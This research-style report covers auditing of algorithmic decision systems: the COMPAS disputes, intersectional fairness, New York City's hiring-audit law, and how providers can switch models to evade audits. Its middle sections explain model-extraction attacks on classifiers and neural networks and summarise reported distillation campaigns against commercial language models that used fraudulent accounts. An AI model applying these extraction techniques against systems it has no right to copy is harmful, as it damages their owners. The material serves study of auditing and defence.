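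The records also contained ordinary mistakes. ProPublica checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75% paired a score with the wrong criminal record. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied a cut-off date only to people who did not reoffend when it built its two-year dataset. The dataset therefore included too many reoffenders, which inflated the base rates and predictive values but had little effect on the error rates at the centre of ProPublica's case.

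A lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, so nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. An auditor therefore cannot use the lender's records to calculate the false negative rate (the share of creditworthy applicants the lender turns away), however many applications the auditor examines.

### What the COMPAS score depends on

ProPublica's regression raised the question of whether the score responded to race or a proxy for it, or only to age and criminal record, which were correlated with race in the data. A table of error rates cannot answer that question. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe gave the reporters the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

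Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula from the recorded scores. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the raw score, from which the 1-to-10 score comes, as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales such as history of violence. Only the two age terms can lower the raw score. At any age, the lowest raw score should therefore belong to someone who was first arrested at that age and has the minimum on every subscale. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age shows what age contributes.

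The guide's formula implies that this edge is a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found that it bends. For general recidivism, the edge fell by 0.056 per year of age up to about 33, by 0.033 per year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that.

This mattered for ProPublica's finding about race because its regression grouped defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old counted as the same age. If black defendants within a band tended to be younger, an effect of age could appear as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores, then used criminal history, with and without race, to try to predict the remainder. With the most accurate of their four methods, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once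 age and criminal history are taken into account.

The analysis by Rudin and colleagues undermines ProPublica's regression more than it clears COMPAS. Criminal history also predicted the remainder of the score poorly, so other factors must have determined much of it. The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, some of which could act as proxies for race. They also found people with long criminal records and very low scores, including one with 22 earlier arrests and the lowest possible score for violence. They could not tell whether these scores came from data-entry errors or were what the formula was meant to produce.

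Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza responded for Northpointe, and Rudin and colleagues quote them in a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza called the guide's equation a "clearly informal description" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope, which comes close to conceding that the dependence on age is not linear. They also said that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues answered that the defendant does not. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the pattern for criminal history became somewhat clearer.

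Anyone able to run COMPAS could have settled the dispute over how its scores depend on age without the source code, by submitting the same questionnaire repeatedly with different ages. But ProPublica and Rudin's team had only the scores of real defendants, whose ages, records and circumstances vary together. ProPublica therefore could not show that race or a proxy had raised anyone's score, and Rudin and colleagues could not confirm their curve relating age to score. Northpointe knew the formula, but outsiders could not check what the company told them. Full disclosure would not have settled the argument over error rates and predictive values, because that argument was about what fairness requires.

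### Unfairness hidden in combinations

An auditor who has chosen a metric still has to decide which groups to compare. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half the population is black and half white, and half of each race are women. A classifier approves only black men and white women. Its approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so an audit of either attribute alone finds parity, even though the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man.

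Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. A later survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports that classifiers trained with common fairness methods often satisfy the constraint for each attribute separately but violate it substantially for combinations of attributes.

Checking four combinations is easy, but the number doubles with every yes-or-no attribute, and 18 attributes give 262,144. Kearns and colleagues weight each group's disparity by its share of the population, so that the data an auditor needs grow only in proportion to the number of attributes. In their example, black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below the average, so the weighted disparity is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The drawback is that even serious mistreatment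 of a very small group produces a small weighted disparity. If the classifier refused everyone in a group that made up 1% of the population and approved half of everyone else, the weighted disparity would be about 0.005.

The harder problem is the computation needed to find a badly treated subgroup. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels better than a trivial guess, even though no available rule may fit them all. In their example, guessing "approved" for everyone is right half the time, while the rule "refused if a black woman, otherwise approved" is right 75% of the time because it picks out a mistreated subgroup. Learning theorists have shown that no efficient method is likely to find such rules in every case, even when the rules are simple combinations of attributes.

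This is a worst-case result. Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often find good rules on real data, and an auditor can use them to look for mistreated subgroups. On a dataset about crime in US communities, Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search groups that could depend on any of 18 protected attributes. If a search finds a mistreated subgroup, anyone can confirm it by counting approvals, ideally on fresh data. If it finds none, the method may still have missed one.

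The auditor also has to limit in advance which sets of people count as groups. If every set counted, an audit would find any classifier that makes mistakes unfair to the group of people it misclassified.

### What staff do with the output

People often make the final decision. Suppose a lending tool recommends approving half the applicants in each of two groups, so the ratio of the groups' approval rates is 1. Loan officers follow every recommendation for group A, but in group B they reject one in four of the applicants recommended for approval and follow the tool on the rest. The final approval rates are 50% and 37.5%, a ratio of 0.75, and the tool's outputs don't show this difference. Officers could also correct a disparity that the tool introduced. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that where scores only inform human judgement, there may be no formal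 decision process to analyse.

Eric Loomis challenged the use of a COMPAS score in helping to decide his sentence, and Wisconsin's supreme court upheld its use in 2016. Rodà quotes a separate opinion in the case saying that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. An auditor cannot tell from the scores whether a judge considered them or relied on them. A judge who wants to take a defendant's youth into account but doesn't know the formula cannot tell how many points the score has already added for it. Rudin and colleagues also say that Broward County made pretrial decisions using the COMPAS score designed for parole, so even a well-validated score could have been the wrong one for the decision.

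### New York City's published ratios

*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that Local Law 144 requires employers to post an audit summary on their website, including the data sources and the impact ratios for different groups, and that penalties start at $500. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Under its proposed rule, the audits cover each category of race, ethnicity and sex that employers report to the federal government. The law sets no minimum ratio. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the term "disparate impact audit" to the law's "bias audit", because the audits measure only one kind of bias and only by race and gender.

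Few audit reports have appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the law's first six months. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

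An employer that publishes no report may still be complying with the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). An employer can decide that its recruiters keep enough discretion to put its software outside the law, and then publish nothing. Published reports are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because employers with bad ratios have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them.

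The State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, compared with the one the department had found (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). A summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The city council has since ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees (New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026)).

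A reader who does find a report needs more than the ratio. Suppose it shows that the tool selected women at 0.75 times the rate of men. If the tool selected 120 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.91, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If it selected 20 of 200 men and 15 of 200 women, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.4, so the tool might favour either sex. The reader cannot tell in either case whether the men and women were equally qualified. Cen and Alur add that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it, so the ratio may not describe who got interviews or jobs.

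For tools that return scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this metric cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the score distribution. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 people in each group score above the median. In group A, those 50 people all score 90, while in group B they all score 60. The published ratio would be 1, but an employer who interviewed only people scoring above 80 would interview nobody from group B.

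## How a classifier is reverse engineered from its outputs

Someone copying a classifier through its outputs may want its exact parameters, a model that gives the same answers, or merely one that does the job equally well. Three queries are enough to recover the toy lender's exact parameters, but recovering those of a small neural network that returns only labels can take billions.

### What an outsider can recover

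*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks an attacker's possible goals by difficulty. Exact extraction is the hardest, because the copy must have the same architecture and parameters as the original. A functionally equivalent copy may differ inside but gives the same output for every possible input. Fidelity is the share of inputs from some population on which the copy gives the same output as the original, so a high-fidelity copy matches on most of those inputs but may differ on others. Task accuracy is the easiest goal, since the copy only has to be right as often as the original. Attackers who want fidelity or accuracy usually train a surrogate model on the original's outputs.

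A copy can be accurate without being faithful, that is, without matching the original's decisions. Suppose the toy lender misjudges 20 of 100 applicants. A perfectly faithful copy makes the same 20 mistakes. A model that misjudges a different 20 is just as accurate, but it agrees with the lender on only 60 of the 100. That model might be good enough for a rival lender, but someone who wants to know which bad loans the toy lender will approve needs a faithful copy.

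Whether exact extraction is possible depends on the model and on what it returns. The toy lender's scores determine its three numbers, but its labels do not, because a lender that doubles all three gives the same labels. Many neural networks are ambiguous in this way even when they return scores. Suppose the toy lender starts to penalise debts above 1 and computes

z = 2·income − debt + 0.5 − 3·max(0, debt − 1).

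The last term works like one neuron of a ReLU network, a common type of neural network. It contributes nothing until debt reaches 1, then lowers z by 3 for each further unit. The lender could also store the penalty as 1.5·max(0, 2·debt − 2), which has the same value for every applicant, so no query can show which version the lender uses. For ReLU networks, Jagielski and colleagues treat functional equivalence as the most an outsider can achieve from outputs.

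*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it. It separates attacks that copy a model's behaviour from attacks that recover its exact properties, including its architecture, training settings and learned parameters. Most of the attacks in the survey train a surrogate model to imitate the target.

### Solving for the toy lender's numbers

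Suppose an outsider knows that the toy lender (without the new penalty) applies a logistic formula to income and debt, but not the weights it uses. The outsider writes the formula as z = a·income + b·debt + c and asks for three scores. Taking the log-odds of a score, ln(score/(1 − score)), undoes the logistic function and gives z.

| Income | Debt | Score | Log-odds (z) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
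| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | c = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | a + c = 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | b + c = −0.5 |

The offset c is therefore 0.5, and subtracting it from the other two log-odds gives a = 2 and b = −1. The outsider now has the lender's whole rule and can calculate any applicant's score without asking again.

A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, which are the weight for each feature and the offset. Each score supplies one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough as long as no equation follows from the others. If the outsider had asked about incomes of 0, 1 and 2 with debt at 0 each time, the third score would have added nothing and the weight on debt would have remained unknown. The outsider can choose all the inputs in advance, and they need not resemble real applicants.

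### The first attacks on commercial services

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the method works on commercial services. At the time, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers train models and query them online, and all four returned scores along with labels. The researchers trained models on public data in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, then tried to recover those models using only the query interface.

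The researchers used 650 queries, one per parameter, to copy a logistic regression on Amazon that recognises handwritten digits. This took 70 seconds. Copying another logistic regression, which predicts income from census data, took 149 seconds and 1,485 queries, including those needed to work out how Amazon converted numeric inputs before applying the model. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the larger attack cost about 15 cents. Both copies gave the same label as the original on every input the researchers tested.

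The researchers also tested the attack on their own computers. Copying a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of training records made no difference, because the attacker solves only for the model's parameters. A neural network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters was harder to copy, because its equations are not linear and the solver may settle on an approximate answer. The copy matched the original on 98.2% of test cases after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

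Decision trees need a different method. A tree gives the same score to everyone who ends up on the same final branch, or leaf, so the score can identify the leaf. Suppose a lender's tree gives an applicant a score of 0.83, and varying the applicant's stated debt changes the score only when the debt passes 2. The tree must split on debt at 2. Repeating this search for every feature and every new leaf maps the whole tree, as long as different leaves have different scores.

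Tramèr and colleagues copied a BigML credit decision tree with 26 leaves in this way, using 1,722 queries. BigML also accepted applications with missing entries, and its answers to these revealed which feature the tree tested next. The researchers used this to cut the number of queries to 1,150.

An attacker who does not know the hypothesis class can guess it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest fitting several families of models to the same recorded answers and checking each on a set of test inputs. They used this approach on Amazon's service to fill gaps in the documentation, such as how the service handled missing values.

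Copying a model can also expose its training data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common method, includes some of its training examples in its formula, so when Tramèr and colleagues solved for the formula, they recovered images resembling the original handwritten digits. In another experiment, they used 41,216 queries to copy a face classifier and then reconstructed recognisable faces of all 40 people in its training data. They estimate that reconstructing the faces by querying the original classifier directly would have taken around 800,000 queries.

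### Extraction from labels alone

An outsider who sees only labels has to find the approval line by closing in on it.

With debt at 0, the toy lender refuses an income of −1 and approves an income of 0, so the line crosses somewhere between them. The outsider queries the midpoint, keeps the half that still contains the crossing, and repeats. Ten steps locate the crossing, at −0.25, to within about a thousandth of a unit. The same search with debt at 1 finds a crossing at 0.25, and these two points determine the line. Together the two searches take 24 queries, including the four starting points, whereas three scores were enough before. The resulting copy approves almost exactly the same people but cannot reproduce the lender's scores.

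Lowd and Meek introduced an attack of this kind in 2005 and applied it to spam filters. When Tramèr and colleagues tried it on their two-class logistic regressions, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations from scores. They needed fewer queries to get an approximate copy by training a surrogate, querying the original where the surrogate was least certain, and training again. With 827 queries on average, the surrogates matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

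More complex models take more queries to copy. For logistic regressions with several classes, reaching a match above 99.9% took an average of 26,000 label queries, about 100 times as many as when the classifier returned scores. For neural networks with one hidden layer, choosing queries near the surrogate's boundary worked little better than choosing them at random. An average of 108,200 queries per network produced surrogates that matched the original on 99.2% of test data and 98.2% of random inputs.

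The number of queries needed to extract a model depends on the kind of model, the number of features, the detail in the outputs and how the queries are chosen. The kind of model can matter more than all the other factors. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks with only two layers take an enormous number of queries to copy exactly, even when they return scores. Such a network can output zero for almost every input and something else in one tiny region, which an outsider can find only by searching. For images whose pixels take 256 values, a network 12 neurons wide can have a region that takes on the order of 256⁴ queries to find, or about 4 billion.

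Jagielski and colleagues designed these networks for the proof, so the result does not mean that ordinary networks are this hard to copy. They also show that there is probably no efficient general method for checking whether two neural networks give the same output for every input, even with the weights of both. Experimenters therefore usually report how often a copy agrees with the original on a sample of inputs.

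### Architecture and training method

Outputs can also reveal details of how a developer built a model. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) trained thousands of handwritten-digit classifiers that differed in 12 attributes, such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the portion of the data used. They sent the same 100 images to 5,000 of these classifiers and trained another model to predict the attributes from the outputs.

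On 1,000 further classifiers, the predictions were right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing. The model identified which portion of the data a classifier had learned from in 90% of cases, compared with 14.3% by chance. In a test on published image classifiers from five architecture families, 100 queries were enough to identify a classifier's family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

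The digit results relied on the probabilities for all ten digits. When Oh and colleagues used only the most likely digit, average accuracy fell to 39.5%, not far above chance, because good classifiers nearly always agree on that digit. Using only the least likely digit gave 54.4%.

Two developers can still produce the same function with different architectures or training data, so these results do not make either one a testable property. The method works because networks built in similar ways tend to give similar outputs. Its answer is therefore only probable, and it is less reliable when the target is unlike the attacker's example networks. In one test, the targets were trained with a different algorithm and larger batches than any of the examples, and the method kept only 64% of its advantage over guessing.

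### Recovering the weights of neural networks

Methods for recovering the weights of a ReLU network work by finding bends in its output. The output follows a straight line as the input changes, and bends only where a neuron switches on or off. In the toy lender with the debt penalty, z falls by 1 for each unit of debt until debt reaches 1, and by 4 for each unit after that. The position of the bend gives the neuron's threshold, and the change in slope gives its effect on z.

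In a network with many layers, the attacker recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate what reaches the second, and continues layer by layer. This becomes harder with depth because small errors in the early layers accumulate, and the attacker can mistake a bend in the output caused by a later layer for one caused by the layer under attack.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov developed this approach in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), borrowing ideas from code-breaking. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), the 2020 method recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million queries, but could not in practice get past the third hidden layer. Liu and colleagues corrected several sources of error and extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each.

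Liu and colleagues recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output of their digit classifier, but about a quarter of the inputs in the range they searched depended on at least one of the missing weights. When they doubled the width to 16 neurons per layer, the attack stalled at the seventh layer.

If a network returns only labels, an attacker cannot see bends in the score, but the boundary between two labels also bends where it meets a neuron's switching point. In the toy lender with the penalty, an applicant needs half a unit more income for each extra unit of debt until debt reaches 1, and two units more for each extra unit after that. An outsider who traces the approval boundary will find this bend. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used such bends to recover trained networks with four and six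 hidden layers from labels alone. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for trained networks this deep. An earlier demonstration used a network whose weights did not come from training.

Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. But they measured agreement on random noise, so the figures do not show how often the copies would agree with the originals on real pictures. The same team's earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), describes an obstacle for deeper networks. A neuron that is almost always active rarely produces a corner, and observing such a corner becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper's remedy is to infer the neuron's weights from the next layer.

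*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports cutting the computation time of label-only attacks by several orders of magnitude, in tests that included LeNet-5, a small convolutional image classifier.

The largest recent result is from December 2026, when Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a block with more than a million parameters from a transformer, the architecture behind most language models (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*). They needed less than one query per parameter because each query returned 256 numbers.

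The attacker had advantages that users of a commercial language model lack. The target was a single synthetic block, whereas a language model stacks many blocks. The attacker could also feed the block any numbers and see its raw output, while an ordinary user types text and gets text back.

| Model | Parameters | Each query returned | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: digit classifier, eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | 6,800 | Raw output | 300 million | Nearly identical output on 75% of the input range |
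| Ito and colleagues: digit and clothing classifiers, four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 13,500 each | Label | 5.3 billion each | Same label on 98.5% and 100% of random inputs |
| Ito and colleagues: digit and clothing classifiers, six hidden layers of 16 neurons | 14,100 each | Label | 106 billion each | Same label on 99.9% and 99.7% of random inputs |
| Zheng and colleagues: one transformer block | 1.05 million | 256 numbers | Under 500,000 | Outputs within 1% of the original's |

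All these attackers knew the architecture in advance and could submit any input. An attacker limited to realistic loan applications would have fewer places to look for bends.

These methods still don't work on most larger classifiers, so outsiders train surrogates to imitate them instead. Jagielski and colleagues did this with an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images, querying it with part of a public collection of 1.3 million images. They argue that a surrogate trained this way cannot match such a model on every input. One of their reasons is a theorem that, for networks with random weights, the number of examples most learning methods need grows exponentially with depth.

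A surrogate can be useful even if it is far from perfect. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and others, who accepted surrogates that agreed with the original about 80% of the time. Inputs designed to fool these surrogates also fooled the original with high probability.

### Copying commercial models by mass querying

AI laboratories say competitors have copied their language models' abilities on a large scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), name six Chinese companies and say these companies have extracted billions of tokens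 (words or pieces of words) since late 2024. A news summary, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), reports 151 million exchanges in one operation attributed to Alibaba. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in July 2026, to extract reasoning that its models leave out of their final answers. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). The aim in such cases is to reproduce a model's skills, not its weights. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are 40,000 times the 400 queries in the toy lender's audit, but 400 queries that return scores are more than enough to copy any of the two-class logistic regressions that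 Tramèr and colleagues tested.

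## How much of a model an audit gives away

An auditor and a copyist may send a model the same queries for different purposes. The toy lender's auditor wants one number, the gap between two approval rates, while a copyist wants a rule that reproduces the lender's decisions. Which of them needs more queries depends on the kind of model and on whether it returns scores or only labels.

### Estimating a gap and copying a model

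Suppose an auditor wants the demographic parity gap to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and assumes nothing about the model. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number of queries. For n random yes-or-no answers, the probability that the observed rate is off by more than t is at most

2·e^(−2nt²).

If each group's estimated approval rate is within 2.5 points of the truth, the estimated gap is within 5. Allowing each estimate a 2.5% chance of missing that margin, the auditor needs 2·e^(−2n·0.025²) ≤ 0.025 by Hoeffding's inequality, or 3,506 queries per group. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the rates lowers this cautious figure to 1,476. The normal approximation, which is accurate for samples this large, lowers it to about 769 per group, or 1,538 in total.

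These figures are the same for a formula with three parameters and a neural network with a billion, but the number of queries needed to copy a model varies widely. A logistic regression with 20 features takes only 21 precise scores to copy. An auditor who copied it could then calculate the gap for any population on file without sending another query. Copying this model takes about a seventieth of the queries that random sampling takes, so an ordinary audit that recorded 1,538 precise scores would collect far more than someone would need to copy it.

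The comparison changes if the model returns only labels. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries to copy a logistic regression this way. But the labels from a random audit are still useful training data. If a linear classifier has d features, a linear rule fitted to its labels for n random inputs typically disagrees with it on a fraction of inputs on the order of d/n. With 20 features and 1,538 labels, that is around 1%.

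Recovering a large network with a million parameters would take about a million queries if each query returned one score, because each score gives one equation. With labels alone, recovering even a small network can take billions of queries. Someone with 1,538 labels from a large network could at best train a rough imitation of it.

### Learning the model in order to audit it

An auditor with a good enough copy can measure the gap on the copy. Yan and Zhang show that if the copy disagrees with the original on a share α of the population, and the smaller group makes up a share p, the gap measured on the copy differs from the original's by at most α/p. Suppose the copy disagrees with the original on 1% of applicants, and the smaller group makes up 20% of the population. In the worst case, all the disagreements fall in that group and go in the same direction, so the group's approval rate, and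 hence the gap, is off by 0.01/0.2, or 5 percentage points.

Active learning methods, which choose each query based on earlier answers, can produce such a copy. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and for well-behaved populations, they need on the order of d·log(1/ε) labels, where ε is the allowed error. Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε². The table omits constant factors, so it shows how the number of labels grows under each method, but not how many queries a real audit would take.

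| Error allowed in the gap | Random sampling | Learning, 20 features | Learning, 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 46 | 23,000 |
| 5 points | 400 | 60 | 30,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 92 | 46,000 |
| 0.1 points | 1,000,000 | 138 | 69,000 |

Learning the model takes fewer queries than random sampling when the model is simple or the auditor wants high precision. For a model with many features, random sampling takes fewer queries at the precision of most audits.

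Yan and Zhang almost completely work out the case where the model is linear and returns only labels, and the features in each group follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several features). The best possible audit takes on the order of d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. Random sampling takes about 1/ε² queries. The auditor can instead use about d queries to find where the model's boundary crosses each feature's axis. These crossings determine how far the boundary is from the group's centre, which determines the approval rate.

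The toy lender shows how this works. Suppose that incomes and debts in some group are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lender's line crosses the income axis at −0.25 and the debt axis at 0.5, and the auditor can find both points by repeatedly halving an interval. The distance r from the group's centre to the line satisfies

1/r² = 1/0.25² + 1/0.5² = 20,

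so r is about 0.22. The centre is on the approval side, so the lender approves everyone up to 0.22 standard deviations beyond it in the direction of the line, which is 59% of the group. But the two crossings also determine the line. The auditor set out to measure an approval rate and ended up with a copy of the lender's rule.

Yadav and colleagues prove that if a method can learn a model exactly in T queries, an auditor can use it to audit the model in T queries, provided the auditor can calculate the audited property once the model is known. Exact learning is therefore enough, but often more than the auditor needs. Two queries that differ only in debt can show that the toy lender is sensitive to debt, even though infinitely many lines still fit both answers. An auditor who only has to pass or fail the lender can stop as soon as every model in the version space has a gap above the tolerance,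 without finding out which one the lender uses.

An audit can prove that a model has a fault while revealing very little else about it. Proving that the fault is absent usually reveals more, because the auditor has to rule out every model that has it. For example, to show that debt has no effect on a linear classifier's decisions, the auditor must rule out every boundary line that tilts by more than a negligible amount.

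### Switching models after the audit

A random sample measures the model the provider was using on the day of the audit. Suppose the auditor certifies the toy lender, keeps its 400 answers, and later checks only that it still gives those 400 applicants the same answers. The lender can switch to any model that agrees on all 400 and still pass. It has answered every query truthfully, unlike a provider that gives false answers during the audit.

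Yan and Zhang cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent for gaming a test. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within ε of the truth whichever model in the version space the provider switches to. They use a small example to show that a random audit can be accurate without being manipulation-proof. Suppose group A has 800 applicants and the hypothesis class shatters them, meaning it contains a model for every possible pattern of approvals and refusals. Every model in the class refuses all of group B, so the gap equals group A's approval rate.

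The auditor queries 400 of the 800 applicants at random, which is enough for an error of about 5 points. If the lender refuses everyone, the auditor correctly reports a gap of zero. If the lender then switches to a model that approves the 400 applicants the auditor did not query, the new model matches every recorded answer but has a gap of 50 points.

A manipulation-proof audit can require far more queries than one that only estimates from a random sample. Suppose group A has a million applicants instead of 800, and the auditor will accept an error of 25 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24 random queries are enough for an estimate this accurate with 90% confidence. A manipulation-proof audit can require at least 500,000, because the provider can change its answer for everyone the auditor didn't query.

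To make an audit manipulation-proof, the auditor has to keep querying until all the models in the version space have nearly the same gap. Yan and Zhang define the number of queries this takes in the worst case by a recursive formula. For a version space V,

- Cost(V) = 0 if the largest and smallest gaps in V differ by at most 2ε
- Cost(V) = 1 + min_x max_y Cost(V[x, y]) otherwise

Here V[x, y] is the set of models in V that give the answer y to the input x. The formula describes a game in which the auditor picks the query x that minimizes the number of queries still needed, assuming an opponent will choose whichever answer y prolongs the audit most. Once the remaining models' gaps differ by at most 2ε, the auditor reports the midpoint of their range, which is off by at most ε.

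Suppose four candidate models have gaps of 0, 2, 20 and 22 points, and ε is 1 point. If the first two candidates approve some applicant whom the other two refuse, a single query about that applicant is enough for the audit. The auditor reports a gap of 1 point if the model approves the applicant and 21 points if it refuses. Two candidates remain in either case, so someone trying to copy the model would need another query to tell them apart.

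No deterministic auditor, one that makes no random choices, can guarantee a manipulation-proof result with fewer queries than the formula gives. Yan and Zhang also prove that, under standard assumptions, even approximating this number is computationally intractable in general. In their practical alternative, the auditor guesses a model, finds a small set of queries that would determine the gap if the guess were right, and sends those queries. The audit ends if the answers match the guess; otherwise, the auditor makes a better guess and tries again. This takes more queries than the optimum, by a factor that grows with the logarithms of the number of models and the number of possible inputs.

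Guarding against a later switch therefore brings the auditor closer to having a copy of the model. The auditor only needs to rule out models with the wrong gap, but the queries that do this also rule out models with the right gap. In the example with a million applicants, the auditor would end up with the lender's decisions on half of group A. Ajarra and Basu point out a drawback for honest providers too. If a provider must keep giving all the answers an auditor used to reconstruct its model, it may be unable to make improvements that would leave the gap unchanged.

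An auditor who can return has a simpler defence against the switch, which works only if the auditor rechecks the same applicants. A second random sample of 769 applicants per group, which the provider could not predict, would reveal the new gap without the auditor having to narrow the version space. Manipulation-proofness therefore matters most when an audit leads to a one-off certificate.

### Models that can fit any answers

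Knowing the hypothesis class helps an auditor only if the class rules something out. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that when the class can fit any labelling of the whole population, no strategy for choosing queries protects against a later switch better than random sampling does. Their proof gives the exact spread between the largest and smallest gaps that remain possible after the audit:

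spread = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

The spread starts at 2 because the gap can range from +1, where the provider approves all of group A and none of group B, to −1, where it does the reverse. Querying 10% of each group reduces the spread only to 1.8. Choosing carefully which applicants to query doesn't help, because in such a class the auditor can't infer anything about one applicant's answer from another's.

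The number of queries in each group matters. If the groups have 200 and 800 members, 100 queries divided in proportion to group size leave a spread of 1.8, while 100 queries in the smaller group alone leave a spread of 1.5. However, an auditor who queried only the smaller group would learn nothing about the larger group's approval rate and so could not estimate the gap.

The theorem also covers auditors who don't know the hypothesis class, since they have to allow for every possible model. Auditors of proprietary systems often don't know the hypothesis class.

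Real models cannot fit everything, so Godinot and colleagues tested how much room for manipulation they leave. They used about 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, and audited a random 10% of each dataset. The better a class of models could fit random labels, the larger the spread that remained after the audit. On the student and income data, the most flexible classes came close to the maximum of 2. But on the income and COMPAS data, the classes that predicted best on new cases were not very flexible and left a spread near zero. A provider that only wants accurate predictions may therefore choose a model that is easy to audit.

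A dishonest provider could choose a flexible class on purpose. In most of the experiments, this reduced the best achievable accuracy by less than one percentage point, which Godinot and colleagues take as evidence that a provider can evade an audit with little sacrifice. The figure probably understates what the provider would lose, because it refers to the most accurate model in the flexible class. A model that widened the gap between groups as far as it could would approve nearly everyone in one group and refuse nearly everyone in the other, and few lenders could make money that way.

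Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a provider can widen the gap after an audit of a given size. Like the 2024 theorem, their result assumes a provider that can fit any labelling. Let N be the number of people whose answers the provider would want to change, which means those it refuses in the favoured group and those it approves in the other. If the auditor makes B queries and the larger group has s members, the provider can always widen the gap by at least

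(N − B)/s,

as long as B is less than N.

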